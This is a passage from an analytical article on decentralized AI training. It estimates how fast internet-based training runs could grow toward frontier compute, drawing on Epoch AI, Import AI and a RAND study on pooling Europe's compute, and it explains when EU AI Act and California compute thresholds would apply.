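Bitcoin's network is much larger because it pays its participants. IREN, a mining company, told investors in November 2024 that the machines and buildings for mining cost $30 million per exahash per second, a measure of how fast machines can make the guesses that Bitcoin rewards. Epoch AI uses that price to estimate that the network's total capacity, about 943 exahashes per second, would cost roughly $30 billion. It estimates that the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site, which could train a model with 3e27 FLOP.

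The comparison with Bitcoin applies only to the money. Bitcoin miners use chips that can't train models, so a training network would have to buy $30 billion of new equipment. Epoch AI also treats that equipment as one efficient data center. If it were spread over 10,000 separate peers, the sixfold efficiency penalty that Epoch AI estimates would reduce the run to the equivalent of 5e26 FLOP in a data center, about the compute used to train Grok 4.

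Bitcoin also has an advantage in how it pays people. Anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly, and the network issues the reward automatically. Checking a training update is harder, and Covenant AI's validator had to test updates on samples of text. A training network also needs a buyer for the finished model, or a cryptocurrency that holds its price without one.

#### How long could fast growth last?

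Epoch AI concludes from the examples of Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also lasted longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as today. Epoch AI says the current fast growth could therefore last three to six years.

Those numbers are inconsistent. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Spreading those increases over three to six years implies growth of only about fourfold a year, slower than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. Even with Bitcoin's resources, 20-fold growth would end around autumn 2028, when the gap would still be roughly 20- to 30-fold if the frontier had kept to its trend. If growth lasted the full six years, it would be too slow to narrow the gap.

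### What do forecasters expect?

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and the author of its December 2025 analysis, thinks a frontier-scale run over the internet is technically feasible but won't happen this decade. He expects developers to solve the problems of unreliable machines and untrusted participants. He also sees several more ways to save bandwidth, many of which haven't been tried at scale or in combination. One is to send part of the model's updates while training continues on the rest. According to Epoch AI, hiding most of the pauses in INTELLECT-1's run this way could have allowed a model twice as large and a run with four times the compute.

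Sevilla doubts that the projects can gather enough chips. Frontier companies have little reason to contribute, since they can afford data centers that work better, which leaves the projects to small companies. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six of the most prominent startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

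Decentralized runs since December 2025 fit Sevilla's doubts better than the 20-fold annual growth rate in the same article. If compute had grown at that rate after Covenant AI announced its model in March 2026, the largest decentralized run would have reached about 4.5e24 FLOP by early December. Even fivefold annual growth would have brought it to 1.6e24 FLOP. No known decentralized run has come close to either figure.

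#### Is the internet too slow?

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (March 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was more skeptical about the technology. Erdil considered frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Every connection along a route adds a fixed delay, and longer routes have more connections. Light in a fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Training each new generation of models also requires sending more data.

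The delays matter most when machines exchange data at every step, and very little in low-communication training. Covenant-72B's peers trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and BlockEden.xyz puts the delay between Bittensor participants at around 100 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of a percent of that time.

Erdil's point about growing models is stronger, because larger models and larger networks both increase the traffic per peer. Covenant-72B also doesn't disprove Erdil's claim about ordinary computers, since each of its peers had at least eight of Nvidia's most expensive GPUs. The run showed that a few powerful servers can train a model together over the internet, but nobody has shown this for thousands of peers or a frontier-sized model.

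Reinforcement learning could weaken the objection because it requires fewer updates between chips. Many machines can generate attempts at problems separately, as they did for INTELLECT-2. If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of frontier training, more of each run would suit scattered machines. Erdil was cautious about this too, and told Transformer that researchers understood the new approach less well.

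#### Far behind but worth following

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, agrees with Sevilla that decentralized runs will probably never match the frontier, as he writes in his newsletter *Import AI* (issue 439, 2026). His main reason, which he gave in a June 2025 issue, is that centralized training will always have less communication overhead. In that issue he also discussed DiLoCoX, the method tested on a 107-billion-parameter model. With DiLoCoX, the model reached a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training, so the faster method clearly reduced quality. The developers didn't disclose how many tokens they used, and Clark thought the models were probably far from fully trained.

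Clark nevertheless calls decentralized training "an important technology to track", mainly for political reasons. Clark counts about five companies that can afford to train a competitive model in any six-month period, perhaps rising to ten in the coming years. Universities, governments and independent groups can't, but they could take part by pooling their hardware. Clark argues that this becomes more important the closer they get to the frontier, even if they never reach it. Clark also imagines decentralized runs producing many of the models on personal devices, while the largest proprietary models stay in the cloud.

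The deadline for one of Clark's forecasts has already passed. In an April 2025 issue of Import AI, Clark predicted a decentralized run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant AI started training Covenant-72B that September. The forecast was right if the run only had to start by December, but probably a few weeks or months too early if Clark meant a finished model.

However, this success is weak evidence of when decentralized compute will catch up, because the forecast was for parameter count rather than compute. Clark had also counted INTELLECT-2 as confirming an earlier forecast of a 30-billion-parameter run, although only its reinforcement learning was decentralized.

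#### An investor's case

Jake Brukhman is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, which invests in decentralized AI companies. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he describes decentralized networks as a third competitor to the United States and China and says they are closing the gap faster than either. He also argues that such networks could solve an economic problem for China's open models, on which about 80% of American AI startups now build, and that the winner of the AI race may not be a country.

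The claim about speed fits the years from 2022 to 2024, when the gap shrank about 30-fold, but not the period since then. Brukhman also describes the networks as training "frontier-scale models", but the largest of them used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. The economic argument is more plausible. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their models, people who depend on them might pay for a replacement, which could give decentralized projects money they lack today. But those people could also pay for an open model trained in a data center.

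### Could larger owners pool their machines?

Governments and large companies could combine far more hardware than volunteers or startups could. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, considers whether Europe could train frontier models by linking data centers in different countries.

Besides a lack of capital, the study identifies three obstacles to European frontier training: too little electricity at any one site, too few chips, and the difficulty of getting governments to agree. Linking sites helps with electricity because grid operators are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and applications can go through different national queues at the same time. It also helps governments agree because more countries share the benefits, but it does not increase the supply of chips.

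At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect around 3.2 million in Europe by 2030, counting confirmed and likely projects, and at least 19.4 million in the United States. Europe's total would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to at most a sixth. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele must count chips more narrowly than Epoch AI, which estimates a world total of at least 12 million, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute numbers.

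Even the current European stock is about 400 times the hardware that contributed to Covenant-72B. If all of it trained a single model at 40% of its peak speed, it could perform Grok 4's 5e26 operations in about four months. But its owners use it for other things, and many of them would have to agree to pool even a tenth of it. By comparison, the two startups with the largest decentralized runs had to recruit only a couple of dozen peers.

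Public machines can handle large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes preparing shared European infrastructure to pretrain a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters. Many had considered this unfeasible because of slow connections between chips. A European pool would also have to combine machines in several countries, which is a different problem.

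Outsiders can also train larger models on donated data-center time, as Open Athena did with Marin 535B-A23B. This avoids the problems of training over the internet.

The largest companies have the most to gain from linking sites. Epoch AI has outlined a ten-gigawatt run that would use spare capacity at 23 gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Kryś and colleagues expect such companies to keep their lead, partly because they can quickly adopt any useful technique decentralized projects invent. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even when they combine several locations.

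Such a run would raise the frontier and widen the gap. A European pool is harder to classify. It would have several owners, but Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend connecting the sites to fiber networks. If the sites used dedicated links instead of the ordinary internet, their run would belong with the multi-data-center runs and would not show that internet training had caught up.

### Legal thresholds

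Some AI laws use training compute thresholds to determine which models are regulated. These thresholds stay the same until lawmakers or regulators change them, so even slow growth in the compute of decentralized runs will eventually reach them.

The table shows how long decentralized runs would take to grow from Covenant-72B's 4.8e23 FLOP to three fixed levels. The last column shows how many contributing peers a run would need to reach each level in 100 days if every peer worked as fast as Covenant-72B's peers did. All figures are calculated from those inputs.

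| Training compute | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 2.8-fold a year | At 5-fold a year | At 20-fold a year | Peers for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 21 | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year | 290 |
| 1e26 FLOP (California) | 210 | 5.2 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 2,900 |
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4, for comparison) | 1,000 | 6.7 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 14,000 |

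If growth is counted from early 2026, decentralized runs would reach 1e25 FLOP in early 2027 at the fastest rate and around the beginning of 2028 at fivefold growth. The 2.8-fold rate already includes the months without a new record, so it has to be counted from December 2026, and runs would then reach 1e25 FLOP in late 2029.

Cost may be a better guide than growth rates. At Covenant-72B's estimated rental cost per operation, a run of 1e25 FLOP would cost about $50 million, a third of the total funding that Kryś and colleagues counted for the six startups. A run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $500 million. One well-funded project could afford the smaller run, but Nous Research's full plan for Consilience would have fallen short of 1e25 FLOP, as would the trillion-parameter model promised on Bittensor if it were trained on only as much text as Covenant-72B.

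#### The EU's threshold for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 1e23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 1e22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

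That change affected INTELLECT-1, whose 6e22 FLOP is six times the proposed level but below the final one. Consilience, at about 2.9e23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B, at 4.8e23, are both above the final level.

The figure is only an indicator, so a model above it may not count if it can do very few things, and a model below it may count if it is versatile enough. The guidelines that contain the figure are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

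Crossing 1e23 is not unusual. When the Commission published the guidelines in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The duties fall on the "provider", the organization that develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Making a model available for download counts as offering it. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B under its own name, so it is a more obvious provider than the people who ran the peers. The European Commission says its guidelines include examples for models that several parties develop together.

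A provider must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of models with public parameters and a free and open license can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative if they don't charge for the models, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

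Developers who start from somebody else's model become providers only if their additional training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and their duties then cover only the changes they made. GPT-JT's fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as its base model's pretraining.

#### What would change at 1e25?

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Act's exemptions for open models do not apply above the threshold.

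A decentralized model that passed the threshold would be presumed highly capable and face extra duties, but passing would not make it illegal or prove it dangerous. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and it must adjust the threshold when technology changes. A decentralized project can't be sure that 1e25 will still be the relevant figure when it reaches that level.

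The security requirement could be especially difficult for a decentralized project to meet. The European Commission says it covers both the model and the physical infrastructure. In a run like Covenant-72B, every peer holds a complete copy of the model on a machine that the developer doesn't control. Publishing the finished parameters makes theft less of a concern, but the machines would still need protection during training.

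The threshold is also well below the frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, passed it with an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold. A decentralized run that reached 1e25 FLOP in 2028 would use less compute than GPT-4 did about six years earlier.

#### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. No decentralized project is known to have revenue near that level, so one that crossed the compute threshold would probably face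 only the first two requirements.

A decentralized run of more than 1e26 FLOP would be a much greater achievement than one of 1e25 FLOP, since it would use almost five times as much compute as GPT-4.
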